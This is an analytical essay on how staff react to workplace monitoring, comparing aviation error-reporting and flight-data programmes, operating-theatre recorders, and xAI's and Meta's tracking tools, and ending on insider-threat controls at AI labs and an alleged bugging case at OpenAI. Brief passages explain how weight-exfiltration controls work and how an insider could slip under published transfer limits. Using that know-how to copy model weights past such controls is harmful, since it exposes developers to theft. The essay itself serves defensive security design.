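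The Allied Pilots Association, the pilots' union at American Airlines, accused the airline of using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses. NBC DFW quotes union official Kevin Cornwell as saying that "discipline for inadvertent safety events must stop" and that the union would not accept a process that labelled its pilots reckless. American's spokesman said the airline had been willing to continue the programme on the existing terms. Delta's managers said the union there thought the airline should not even interview a pilot who had filed a report.

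Delta's programme came back in a revised form after the FAA pressed both sides to agree. It was modelled on the programme at Northwest Airlines, which had merged with Delta. American's programme returned on 27 March 2009, and Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009) called it the last big programme to return.

All this is fairly good evidence that unions will give up a safety programme they believe in if they think it exposes their members to discipline. It is weaker evidence that fear of punishment was the only reason. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines' Safety Program Demise* (2008) noted that American's programme ended during contract negotiations, and an editorial in AeroSafety World (2008) described the failure as part of a long history of bad relations between managers and staff. Robert Sturgell, the acting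 head of the FAA, complained of people using safety "as a chip at the bargaining table" (quoted in eTurboNews' *Can Obama make airlines unions get along*). Most of the other programmes carried on under the same federal guidance, so the failures at these four airlines had a lot to do with how their managers and unions got along.

The programmes' renewal requirement made things worse. Every two years the airline, the union and the FAA all had to agree to continue, which gave each of them a regular opportunity to leave. Billy Nolen, a safety manager at American, thought the problems would probably not have come up without this requirement. Rory Kay, safety chairman of the Air Line Pilots Association, wanted to keep some form of renewal because people change jobs and new people have to earn trust. The FAA has since made the programmes continuous, though any party can still withdraw at any time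 for any reason.

The FAA has also become more lenient towards pilots who report their errors. In 2009 it still sent a warning notice or letter of correction to a pilot whose error it knew about from another source, even if the committee had accepted her report. It stopped in October 2015. But federal leniency cannot make up for distrust of the employer. When Comair's mechanics left their own programme in 2010, their union accused both the airline and the FAA of punishing people who had filed reports, according to AIN's *Comair Mechanics Pull Out of FAA Safety Program* (2010).

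None of the disputes shows whether individual pilots report less when they fear discipline, because union leaders and managers ended the programmes, and pilots then no longer had a protected way to report. A proper test would compare the number of reports before and after an airline disciplined someone who had filed one.

### What protected records can hide

On 16 January 2006, a contract mechanic in El Paso, Texas, was killed while looking for an oil leak on an airliner's engine as two pilots ran it. Within 24 hours, the pilots asked the committee for the airline's reporting programme to accept the accident into the programme. The committee accepted it, and the pilots received letters of warning.

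An FAA inspector thought the pilots had been reckless to run the engine at high power at a passenger gate, and complained to the Office of Inspector General. Federal accident investigators later found that the airline's poor training of contract mechanics had contributed to the accident, as had the airport's failure to publicise a ban on such engine tests near the terminal. So the committee may have been right about the pilots. But its FAA member, who had once flown for the same airline, passed the inspector's confidential complaint to the airline and the union.

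The Office of Inspector General objected that a programme meant to uncover hidden dangers should not have accepted a report about a fatal accident that investigators already knew about. It also wanted to find out whether other committees had accepted reports about accidents, but confidentiality rules kept it from seeing the airlines' records. In one quarter, an airline's staff filed 310 reports that led to only three listed safety improvements, and nobody outside the airline could tell what the other reports contained.

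The FAA replied that pilots might be more candid in a protected report, written within a day, than in an interview with federal investigators. The Office of Inspector General rejected this, arguing that aviation professionals would understand their duty to be candid with an investigator. That is how people ought to behave, but the programme exists because they often don't. The complaint about access is harder to answer, because if even a government auditor can't see the records, the public has to trust that the committees are excluding reckless conduct. Letting an independent auditor read a sample of the records under the same duty of confidentiality would address much of this concern without exposing any pilot.

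Courts also threaten confidentiality. After a Comair jet took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006 and 49 people died, a federal judge upheld an order to release the airline's voluntary reports. The victims' families had good reason to want to know what pilots had already reported. The judge reasoned that Congress could have protected such reports but never had. Federal law now limits disclosure of both these reports and flight monitoring data.

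Defenders of secrecy argue that people would report almost nothing without it. AeroSafety World cites an estimate, from its publisher and others, that about 98% of the information from voluntary programmes would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. Those threats would plausibly reduce reporting, but the 98% figure deserves little weight because it comes from people campaigning for legal protection.

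### Recorders in operating theatres

Some surgeons work with a recorder modelled on the aircraft black box. *Implementation of the Operating Room Black Box Research Program* describes how it captures sound, video and data about the patient and the room, which experts and software analyse to see how the team performed. Nearly 40 hospitals use such recorders, according to *Why nearly 40 hospitals use AI black boxes for surgeries* in Becker's Hospital Review.

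The surgeon Teodor Grantcharov, who invented the operating-room black box, concluded early on that colleagues would use it only if they felt safe from repercussions. The system therefore blurs faces, distorts voices and deletes recordings within 30 days. But hospital administrators can still see the operating room number until the recording is deleted, as a newsletter reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation points out. With a staff rota, that could be enough to work out who was there. *Are Black Boxes the Future of OR Safety*, from the theatre nurses' association AORN, adds that lawyers might be able to subpoena the recordings in malpractice cases.

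Surveys suggest that hospital staff both like the idea of being recorded and worry about it. Gordon, Reed and colleagues, in *Perceptions of safety culture and recording in the operating room*, surveyed 43 people before their hospital installed the recorder and found generally positive attitudes. The 50 Ontario nurses surveyed in *Operating Room Black Box (ORBB)* leaned towards thinking the device could improve safety, but 88% had never worked with one.

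A larger French survey, *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room*, had 831 respondents, most of them surgical or anaesthesia professionals. Among the professionals, 80.7% saw educational benefits and 77.8% had concerns about privacy. If both figures describe the same people, at least 58% held both views.

People who have never worked under a camera are poor predictors of how they will act once one is running. MIT Technology Review's *What using artificial intelligence to help monitor surgery can teach us* reports that staff at one hospital turned the cameras round or deliberately unplugged them, and that some surgeons and nurses refused to work in rooms that had them. Surgeons there took up to six months to get used to the system. Things went better once staff understood the safeguards, partly through one-to-one conversations.

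Protection may have led to acceptance in that account, but staff may also have got used to the camera or given up opposing it. Surveying the same staff before and after installation, and counting refusals, would help to separate these explanations. AORN says that acceptance rises over time when hospitals use the recorder for learning, but the study it cites for this appears, from its title, to be about how surgical teams adapt to uncertainty.

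The evidence that recording benefits patients is also thin, since AORN cites the same study for a measurable fall in harm. Hospitals have found practical uses for the recordings, such as studying how staff position patients to avoid nerve injuries. But this is very little compared with the hundreds of randomised trials on feedback to clinicians, and Becker's Hospital Review reports that some staff resisted recording because so little evidence supported it.

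Operating theatre staff also have more to lose from being recorded than pilots do from flight data monitoring. A recording of an operation includes jokes, arguments and moments of hesitation, and blurring a face does not make a remark less embarrassing to the person who made it. A researcher's prompts to an internal model are more like these conversations than like a log of bank angles. An AI developer should therefore expect its staff to be warier of prompt logs than pilots are of flight data, even if it offers the same protection.

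### Which terms survive when the target is a thief?

The same few terms recur where professionals have accepted being recorded, or where employers have tried to persuade them to accept it. No study has tested these terms separately, so we can't say which matter most. But we can fairly easily see which would still make sense if the purpose were to catch deliberate rule-breaking, such as an employee copying an AI model's weights.

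| Term | Example | Does it still work against a deliberate wrongdoer? |
|---|---|---|
| The employer fixes the purpose in advance | An airline's agreement with its pilots' union | Yes |
| Honest mistakes do not lead to punishment | Accepted error reports | Yes, but it gives the wrongdoer no reason to come forward |
| Reviewers do not see names | Flight data | Only until there is something to investigate |
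| A trusted colleague controls access to names | The gatekeeper | Not if the colleague can block an inquiry or warn the suspect |
| The employer deletes the record early | Theatre recordings, after 30 days | No, because a theft may come to light months later |
| Staff can end the arrangement | Error reporting programmes | No, because a thief's colleagues could switch off the alarm without meaning to help him |
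| Staff can see what the record has improved | Changes in training after error reports | Rarely, because an alarm that deters theft produces nothing to show |

Relying on summaries also fails at an AI lab. One steep turn matters little among thousands of flights, but one stolen model could matter enormously, and an average would hide it. Publishing the exact limits is riskier for a lab than for an airline. Pilots who know that the software flags a bank of 45 degrees will try to stay below it, which is what the airline wants. But a lab employee could use a published limit on file transfers to avoid the alarm, by copying the weights in smaller pieces.

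Aviation deals with deliberate wrongdoing mainly by denying protection to criminal and deliberate acts, which the FAA can pursue with evidence from other sources. An AI developer could do something similar by keeping two records under different rules. A record of near misses and failed safety checks could go, with names hidden, to a gatekeeper whom the researchers helped to choose. A second record, from a narrow alarm on the model weights, would identify people from the start, and staff would know that it existed and what it was for. Researchers could have a say in both sets of rules but no veto over an investigation.

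Keeping the protected record separate from security investigations is hard under pressure. After a serious leak, someone in security will notice that the record might contain a clue and ask to look at it just this once. If the company agrees in a case outside the exceptions it set in advance, its researchers will have the same complaint as the pilots at American Airlines, and the next person who has a near miss may not report it.

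## How have staff at AI companies reacted to monitoring so far?

xAI and Meta announced in 2025 and 2026 that monitoring software was compulsory, rather than working out the terms with staff as airlines did with pilots' unions for flight data monitoring. Staff at both companies protested. At about the same time, a Meta employee built a ranking of how much colleagues used AI, and some of them ran pointless tasks to climb it. There is little direct evidence on how people at AI companies react to records of their work, and these cases make up much of it, though none of the records was meant for safety.

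### xAI's tutors and Hubstaff

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, employs people it calls tutors to train its chatbot, Grok. In July 2025 it told a group of them to install Hubstaff, a program that employers use to track staff. The story comes from Grace Kay, a Business Insider reporter who based it on internal documents and messages, and People Matters' *Elon Musk xAI pushes staff to install surveillance software on personal laptops* gives a detailed summary. Tutors who had not yet received a company laptop had to put the program on their own by 11 July. xAI had reportedly run out of laptops to hand out.

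Hubstaff logs which apps and websites people use and can track their mouse and keystrokes. Tutors also had to switch on screen capture. In a company-wide email, xAI's personnel department said the software would "streamline work processes" and give "clearer insights into daily tutoring activities". According to the documents, xAI planned to use it to evaluate performance, study how tutors worked and log their hours. The company already had one system for clocking hours and another, Starfleet, that timed each task and recorded what tutors did in the app. Hubstaff therefore mainly added a view of everything else on the screen, which on a personal laptop could include a tutor's private activity. xAI said the software would track only working hours.

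Several xAI tutors objected to the monitoring software on Slack. One reportedly resigned in a message calling it "surveillance disguised as productivity", and dozens of colleagues reacted in support. xAI suggested that worried tutors create a separate user profile for work or put their $50 monthly technology allowance towards a new laptop.

After Business Insider asked about the policy, xAI said that tutors waiting for a company laptop could delay installing Hubstaff until it arrived. It was unclear whether this also applied to people who had already complied or had bought their own machines. xAI kept the software and did not change what it recorded. The order of events suggests that the reporter's questions influenced the company more than the complaints on Slack did, although she might never have heard about the policy if nobody had complained.

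Tutors were in a weak position to demand more. *xAI cut Grok AI's data team* (Gülen, 2025) reports that xAI laid off at least 500 of them by email in September. Nothing connects the layoffs to the protest, but they show that xAI thought it could easily replace the tutors.

*xAI workers balked over training request to help "give Grok a face"* (Belanger, 2025) describes a project in which xAI, the tutors' employer, also asked staff to record videos of their facial expressions so that Grok could learn to interpret emotions. Dozens expressed concerns and many objected. Their complaint was about becoming training material, as the project did not involve checking their work. Meta faced the same complaint on a much larger scale the following spring.

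### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026 Meta told staff that it was installing new software on its American employees' computers. *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a Reuters story in Khaleej Times, reports that the Model Capability Initiative, or MCI, would record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots in work-related apps and websites. Meta wanted the data to teach AI agents ordinary computer skills, such as choosing from a dropdown menu. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company would use the data only to train models and not to assess anyone's performance.

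Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth's replies to employees' questions about the monitoring. When someone asked about opting out, he wrote that "there is no opt out on your work provided laptop". Gmail was among the recorded apps, so he suggested that anyone with concerns might not want to check personal email at work. When asked about a privacy review, he said the project had completed "the usual kind". In the same week, Meta confirmed it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and many employees concluded they were training their own replacements.

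Opponents of Meta's collection of employee data to train ML models began circulating a petition in early May. A user called reasonableklout posted the text as *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*. The petition demanded that Meta stop collecting this data from employees, contract workers and interns. It said that leaders had not produced a completed privacy review when staff asked for one, that executives had been able to opt out, and that the data might leak. Signatories gave their names and job titles when layoffs were less than two weeks away.

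On 12 May, flyers protesting Meta's mouse-tracking software appeared in several of its American offices, in meeting rooms and on vending machines and toilet paper dispensers. Protesters used them to ask whether people wanted to work at the "Employee Data Extraction Factory", according to a Reuters story in Allwork.Space's *Meta Employees Protest Mouse-Tracking Software Amid Growing Unrest* (2026). The flyers and a petition cited the American law that protects workers who organise for better conditions. In Britain, where Meta had not installed the software, some of its employees started a union drive.

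Some employees resisted more quietly. A WIRED article from that week reports that some who were reluctant to sign the petition kept delaying the installation and put up with a recurring notification. Two employees told WIRED that Meta had taken down some of the posters, though the ones in bathrooms seemed to last longer. Meta declined to comment on the removals.

*Meta's AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026), a Reuters story on Allwork.Space, reports that one employee analysed MCI's log files with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and posted the results internally. She found that Meta had attached MCI to its existing data security software, which gave it access to people's code changes, the web addresses they visited and anything they copied and pasted, and that MCI stored this data unencrypted. Colleagues repeated the analysis and got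 the same result. Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not answer questions about them, and the post later disappeared.

If she was right, Meta had turned a system for protecting data into a source of training material. An AI developer that installs monitoring against insider threats should expect its staff to ask whether it will also train on the data. Her analysis also shows that technical staff can inspect the monitoring system and publish what they find, which studies of lorry drivers and restaurant servers could not show. Engineers may use their skill to get round a log, but the best-documented use of it at Meta was to hold the company to its description of the software.

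### What the protests changed

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended MCI at a company meeting in May. He said that AI models "learn from watching really smart people do things" and that nobody was using the data for surveillance or to track performance.

Meta relaxed the monitoring somewhat on 2 June. Allwork.Space's *Meta Scales Back Employee Tracking Plan After Internal Backlash* (2026) describes a memo, seen by Reuters, in which Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in the unit that builds Meta's models, said staff could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for an exemption. His team had also reduced the software's battery use. Some employees had complained that the software used up a month's home internet allowance within days.

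Meta exempted a fairly narrow group of employees from keystroke tracking. *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash* (Tolomia, 2026) lists remote workers with limited bandwidth, people who regularly handle sensitive information, and people who can't easily keep a laptop plugged in. It doesn't list objecting in principle as grounds for exemption. But unless Meta also limited the number of pauses, anyone could have avoided tracking for an eight-hour day by using 16 half-hour pauses.

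A pause button does little harm when the purpose of monitoring is to train a model, because the company needs many examples but no particular half-hour. In a safety log it would be a serious flaw, because staff could pause recording during the conduct the log is meant to capture, just as a police officer can switch off a camera.

Counts of signatures on the Meta petition vary, partly because people kept signing. Tolomia cites a BBC figure of more than 1,500 in early June. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* gives more than 1,600 later that month, and Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) gives more than 1,800. The figure of nearly 20,000 that sometimes appears is the number of people who saw one engineer's internal post supporting the petition.

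Meta had 78,865 staff in May, according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026), so 1,800 signatures would be about 2.3% of them. The share was probably higher among staff who had the software on their laptops, since it was installed only in the US. Signing one's name shortly before layoffs takes courage, and more people surely disliked MCI than signed. Nobody has published an anonymous survey of the staff, so the number is unknown.

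Meta paused MCI only when the data proved insecure. Employee data in 45,000 database tables had been open to anyone inside the company, according to an internal security notice on 22 June. WIRED says that the tables included prompts, private conversations and performance data. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) reports that the pause came the same day. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly looked at the data. Some employees still saw the tool running during the pause, according to TechRadar's *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech*.

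By mid-September Meta had not restarted MCI. Business Standard reports that the company calls the programme suspended, not cancelled, and has indicated that taking part would be optional if it came back. Meta has not said whether it ever used the data to train a model.

Six weeks of protest won employees a pause button and some exemptions, but Meta paused the whole program only after an internal data leak. The protest probably still mattered, because the petition had predicted a leak, and it would have been awkward for Meta to resume compulsory recording after one happened. A former employee who had campaigned against MCI said in *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* that leaders had "doubled down" when workers raised the risks.

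The leak also exposed a weakness in Meta's promise to employees that it would not use the data to judge their performance. The promise limited how the data could be used, but it did not stop a curious manager from opening the tables. An AI developer that wants staff to believe a similar promise about their prompts would do better to show them who can open the log and to keep a record of everyone who opens it.

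### Why did Meta record only its American staff?

European data protection law is the most likely reason. Platformer and *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* (Carolan, 2026) both say that it rules out this kind of tracking. That may be a little too strong, since the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows an employer to process personal data if it has a legal basis and meets certain conditions. But MCI would have struggled to meet those conditions.

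Consent is a doubtful legal basis at work because employees may not feel free to refuse. European law also requires companies to use data only for purposes compatible with the one they collected it for. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group NOYB, told Reuters that feeding an employee's work chat into an AI model does not meet this requirement. Meta said it would separate the data from employees' identities as a safeguard and so could not look up or delete one person's records, but European law requires companies to be able to do that.

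Meta has not publicly said that the law is the reason for the limit, and the limit did not keep European staff out of the data completely. If someone in Dublin emailed a colleague in California who had the software running, MCI captured the message. Meta told the Irish regulator that such data did not fall within the tool's "primary purpose". An AI developer with offices on both sides of the Atlantic would have the same problem with any log of its American staff's messages, because many of the conversations would include staff in Europe, where the law is stricter.

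### The token leaderboard

A few weeks before MCI, Meta employees were competing to appear in a record of their own work. One employee had used company data to build a leaderboard on the internal network that ranked coworkers by how many tokens they used. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process, and the number a person uses roughly measures how much work she gives to AI. Munis (2026) reports in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that the leaderboard tracked more than 85,000 employees and listed the top 250, who did not include Zuckerberg. Its creator named it Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's model Claude, and heavy users earned titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard".

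The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* cites The Information's report that employees used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each, and that the top user used 281 billion. If the top user's total also covers those 30 days, it is roughly 400 times the average and works out to more than 100,000 tokens a second. Nobody could read even a small part of that, and using so many tokens would have taken a great many AI agents working at once.

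Some of the use was padding. The Decoder reports that some employees left agents running for hours to raise their numbers. Shopifreaks' *Meta's Claudeonomics AI token leaderboard was taken down* (2026), a less reliable source, adds that some told agents to make meaningless changes to code or set up bots that transcribed things. It also quotes a Meta employee who said the wasted energy "would be comical if it wasn't so tragic". None of these reports gives the number of people who did this, so we can't tell whether padding was a small part of the 60 trillion tokens or most of it.

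Meta employees gamed their scores, as the English hospitals did, but here the only reward was a silly title. Perhaps status among colleagues was enough. Meta was also urging staff to use AI agents even when doing so slowed them down, and employees had been expecting layoffs for weeks, so some may have padded their scores for fear that a low one would count against them.

Meta staff had some reason to think that managers could see figures on their token use. Munis cites a report in The Information that Meta also had an official dashboard of token use, aimed at software engineers. The reports on Claudeonomics don't show that anyone at Meta used its figures or the dashboard's in an appraisal, and they don't mention any promise not to.

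Claudeonomics disappeared two days after The Information wrote about it. In a message left in its place, its makers called it "a fun way for people to look at tokens" and said they were shutting it down because someone had shared the data outside the company. Meta said the employee had taken it down without being asked.

According to The Information (2026), Meta planned in June to limit employees' token use because its internal AI costs had reached billions, just weeks after it had pushed them to adopt AI tools. An employee who padded her score in April to look keen could therefore look wasteful in June because of the same log.

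AI developers could easily produce a leaderboard of this kind by accident. They already measure how much their staff use internal models, at least to allocate computing power, and at Meta one enthusiastic employee turned such data into a ranking. If a developer counted safety tests in the same way, a researcher could have an agent run thousands of trivial ones overnight.

### Comparing the three tools

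| | Hubstaff at xAI | MCI at Meta | Claudeonomics at Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Appraising tutors and logging hours | Training AI agents | Fun and status |
| What it recorded | Apps, websites and screens, sometimes on personal laptops | Keystrokes, clicks and screens on company laptops | Number of tokens used |
| Who introduced it | The company | The company | An employee |
| Staff's bargaining power | Weak | Moderate, but layoffs were coming | Hardly tested |
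| Main responses | Objections on Slack, one reported resignation | Petition, flyers, delayed installation | Competition and padding |
| Result | A delay for people waiting for a company laptop | Pauses and exemptions, then suspension after a leak | Its creator took it down |

Staff objected more to the more intrusive tools, broadly as earlier research would predict. People protested against having their screens recorded, but hardly anyone seems to have minded having their tokens counted until colleagues began wasting tokens. Ravid and colleagues' results would also suggest more trouble from monitoring used to appraise people, yet the protest was louder at Meta, which had ruled out appraisal, than at xAI. This is partly because Meta has far more staff than xAI had tutors. Meta's employees also had a worse fear than a poor appraisal, because the company had said the data would help AI agents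 do their kind of work.

That aim is probably also the biggest difference between MCI and flight data monitoring. Pilots gain from safer flying and have a union to negotiate the terms. Meta's staff had no representative in the process and would gain little from an agent that could use dropdown menus.

Staff with more bargaining power won bigger concessions, but two companies are too few to establish a pattern. Meta's engineers could organise a petition, attract reporters from several large news organisations and credibly threaten trouble with regulators, yet they won only a pause button before the data leaked.

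### Would frontier researchers react in the same way?

Tutors and general software engineers are not the people whose conduct matters most for AI safety. Meta trains advanced models, and at least one research scientist signed the petition, but most of its staff work on other things and nobody has counted the signatures by job. A researcher whom several labs want to hire may not need to object in public if she can tell the head of her lab that she will leave.

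She might be more willing to accept a log kept for safety. None of the three tools was built to show whether someone had skipped a risk check or copied a model's weights. A log built for that purpose would probably cause less anger than MCI, but this is a guess based on the pilots' case, not a finding about AI companies.

But some of the objections at Meta had little to do with training AI and would apply equally to a safety log. Staff complained that executives could opt out, that the software collected more than the company had said, and that nobody would show them a completed privacy review. A developer could address all three complaints without weakening the log by recording executives on the same terms as other staff, publishing a full list of what it collects, and letting staff read the privacy review.

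The coverage probably makes AI company staff look more hostile to monitoring than they are. Reporters learned about these tools from people unhappy enough to pass on internal messages. WIRED spoke to 16 current and former Meta employees about morale, and people who had installed MCI and forgotten about it had little reason to get in touch. The disputes at OpenAI over leak investigations and dismissals involve people closer to frontier research, but these disputes also became public because someone objected.

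There seems to be no well-documented case of staff at a frontier AI developer asking for fuller records of their own work so that others could check it. The closest example of voluntary recording is Claudeonomics, which was a game. Such requests may well happen without outsiders hearing of them, since an engineer asking for better approval records on her team is too ordinary to report.

Meta's petitioners did want one kind of record, proof that their managers had carried out the privacy reviews required by company rules. According to WIRED, Bosworth acknowledged to employees after the leak that the programme had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review.

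## Can insider-threat controls catch insiders without silencing critics?

Meta's staff could reasonably argue that a tool that tracked their use of dropdown menus made nobody safer. Controls against insider threats are harder to object to, because one employee who copied a frontier model could hand it to a rival company or a foreign government. But someone who takes documents to expose a danger can leave almost the same trail as someone who wants to sell them.

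OpenAI faced both problems in the first half of October 2026. Prosecutors charged one of its engineers with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. Three safety researchers the company had dismissed said their treatment was frightening former colleagues into silence. No public evidence connects the two cases.

### What the controls do

An insider-threat programme usually has four parts:

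- Limits on access keep most staff away from most secrets. A researcher who works on speech can't open a language model's weights unless her job changes.
- Two-person approval requires a second employee to agree before anyone does something dangerous, such as moving weights to another computer.
- Anomaly detection compares what each person does with what she or her colleagues normally do, and raises an alert when the difference is large. Downloading 4,000 files at three in the morning would probably trigger one.
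- Investigation starts from an alert, a tip or a discovered theft. Someone searches the logs, perhaps interviews people, and decides whether to call the police.

When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it described two-person approval for access to its weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The speed limit works because weights are large. For example, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours at one gigabit a second. If the company capped outgoing traffic at one megabit a second, the same copy would take about three months, which would give the security team time to notice.

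Access limits, approvals and speed caps apply to everyone alike, so refusing a request doesn't mean accusing anyone. They are also fairly easy to test, since the company can ask its own engineers to try to get round them. Their main weakness is that people find them tedious and may approve requests without reading them. Such approvals won't stop a thief, especially one who can choose which colleague to ask, so it helps if the system picks the approver.

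Anomaly detection is different because it identifies a particular person, whom someone then has to judge. That judgement is where a programme can do the most harm to people who have done nothing wrong.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, of whom 5 are malicious. Its detection software flags 90% of malicious people and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. That sounds accurate. The software should flag 4.5 of the 5 malicious employees on average, but 1% of the other 4,995 is about 50 innocent people. The chance that a flagged person is malicious is therefore

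4.5 / (4.5 + 49.95) ≈ 8%.

Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When the target is very rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces far more innocent suspects than guilty ones. The figures are invented, and five malicious employees is probably too many for most companies. The table varies the figures one at a time.

| Change | Innocent people flagged | Malicious people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is malicious |
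|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 4.5 | 8% |
| Only one employee is malicious | 50 | 0.9 | 2% |
| The software catches every malicious person | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| False alarms fall from 1% to 0.1% | 5 | 4.5 | 47% |
| An independent second check flags 90% of the malicious people and 5% of the innocent people who reach it | 2.5 | 4.05 | 62% |

Reducing false alarms helps a great deal, while catching more of the guilty barely helps. A second check also helps a great deal, but only if it relies on different evidence. An investigator who reads the same log and finds the same download suspicious adds nothing. However, adding a second check means the programme misses about one malicious person in five instead of one in ten.

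Repeated assessments make the problem worse. If the software assesses everyone once a month and its errors are independent from month to month, about 11% of innocent staff, or nearly 570 people, will trigger at least one alert in a year. In practice the errors probably aren't independent, and the same few people will trigger alerts repeatedly because their work is unusual.

Some of those people will be critics or work with critics. Imagine that 100 of the 5,000 staff have jobs that involve reading other teams' results, collecting evidence of problems and writing to outside safety organisations. This work looks odd to software that has learned what a typical engineer does, so suppose the software wrongly flags 10% of them, compared with 1% of other staff. They would then make up 2% of the staff but about 17% of the false alarms (10 out of 59), even though nobody had set out to target them.

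A company could reduce this bias by comparing safety staff with each other and by checking every few months which teams its alerts flag. An alert that indicates an 8% chance of guilt is a good reason for a trained investigator to look quietly at a few more records, but a poor reason to suspend the employee and an even worse reason to tell her manager.

### Support as well as surveillance

Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division, which has studied insider cases since 2001, suggests that employers can also keep some employees from becoming threats. It and the US Secret Service examined 49 cases of computer sabotage by insiders and reported in 2005 that most of the insiders had acted after a bad experience at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute with the employer.

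A later report by Andrew Moore and colleagues, *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), looked at three things that might keep employees loyal: interest in the job, good relations with co-workers, and perceived organisational support. Perceived organisational support is the belief that one's employer values one's work, cares about one's well-being and treats people fairly. In a small survey of organisations, those with more perceived support had less insider misbehaviour, and support seemed to matter more than the other two. Moore and colleagues proposed using it alongside monitoring and restrictions.

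The survey was exploratory and can't show which came first, because an organisation may well become a less pleasant place to work after a theft. But the idea fits other evidence, including Thiel's finding that monitored people broke fewer rules if they thought their employer was fair. In the deterrence condition, support may raise the moral cost of doing wrong, whereas monitoring raises the chance of getting caught.

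It also gives employers another reason to worry about false alarms. If security questioned each of the 50 innocent people in the example, some would come away with the kind of grievance that often appears in the sabotage cases. Support is less likely to stop someone who took the job to steal, or someone a foreign government is paying or threatening. A company that fears spies as well as angry engineers needs access limits, however well it treats people.

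### The recorder at OpenAI

The best-documented recent case of alleged insider wrongdoing at a frontier developer involved a hidden audio recorder, not model weights. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises a criminal complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. On about 30 September, staff found the recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The complaint alleges that Alfozan had put it there about two days earlier.

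He is presumed innocent, and the complaint contains only allegations. His lawyer, William Pernik, called them "wholly out of character". The single charge, using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, carries up to five years in prison.

Part of the case rests on what he typed into an AI tool that OpenAI provides for its staff. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which draws on the complaint and a BBC report, describes questions about building addresses, room capacities, calendars, and where executives and outside partners held meetings. One was "can you list today's meeting in this room". The BBC dated the questions to between 17 August and 16 September. According to a later court filing, reported in a Reuters story in AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), he also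 used such a tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to find out who was likely to meet Saudi ministers.

*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the prompts about building a recorder allegedly came from a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife, whom the complaint does not charge. They included requests to build a recorder that ran continuously and to encrypt its memory card. If the allegations are true, Alfozan appears to have deliberately kept the prompts that would have been hard to explain out of the company's tool, which he used for questions any new employee might ask. When Gioino wrote, it was not known whether the chatbot was ChatGPT, so OpenAI may or may not have held a record of those prompts too.

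Gioino asked OpenAI whether the internal prompts had alerted anyone before the discovery, but had received no answer when the article appeared. An alarm on such prompts would have been hard to design. People at a company of several thousand constantly ask where meetings are, so software that flagged those questions would have produced a huge number of false alarms for one true one.

Once staff had found the recorder, though, the base rate changed completely. Investigators now knew that someone with access to the building had planted a device on about a certain date, so they no longer had to work out which of 5,000 people might be planning something. A month of questions about executive meeting rooms became useful evidence of who had planted it. OpenAI said its own models helped to analyse the device and identify the employee (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording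 device*). The case is therefore some evidence for keeping prompt logs that investigators can consult after an incident, but hardly any for constantly scanning them for suspicious people.

Cameras helped at least as much. Gioino reports that footage showed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, although only executives and their assistants could reserve it. The room had no camera inside when the recorder was placed there. OpenAI had one there by 5 October, and prosecutors say it filmed him looking behind the television that day. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in a printer room and found a second, similar device with his wallet and identity card.

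Important parts of the story remain unproven. OpenAI copied the recorder's memory card, but investigators could not recover or decrypt any of the files, so in mid-October it was still unknown whether the device had captured a conversation. The company said then that it had no sign the employee had taken weights, source code or customer data. By late November prosecutors were alleging that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026).

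His links to Saudi Arabia are the most contested part. Prosecutors said that he was days away from leaving the country, and that a Saudi military official paid for his wife and son to fly out the day after his arrest. His lawyers replied that he had bought the family's original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, for two months of paternity leave (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*). According to a Reuters story in AsiaOne, a member of the Saudi royal family also kept in touch with him and wanted to hire him for an AI startup in the kingdom. That could be a motive for spying, but engineers in San Francisco often get job offers.

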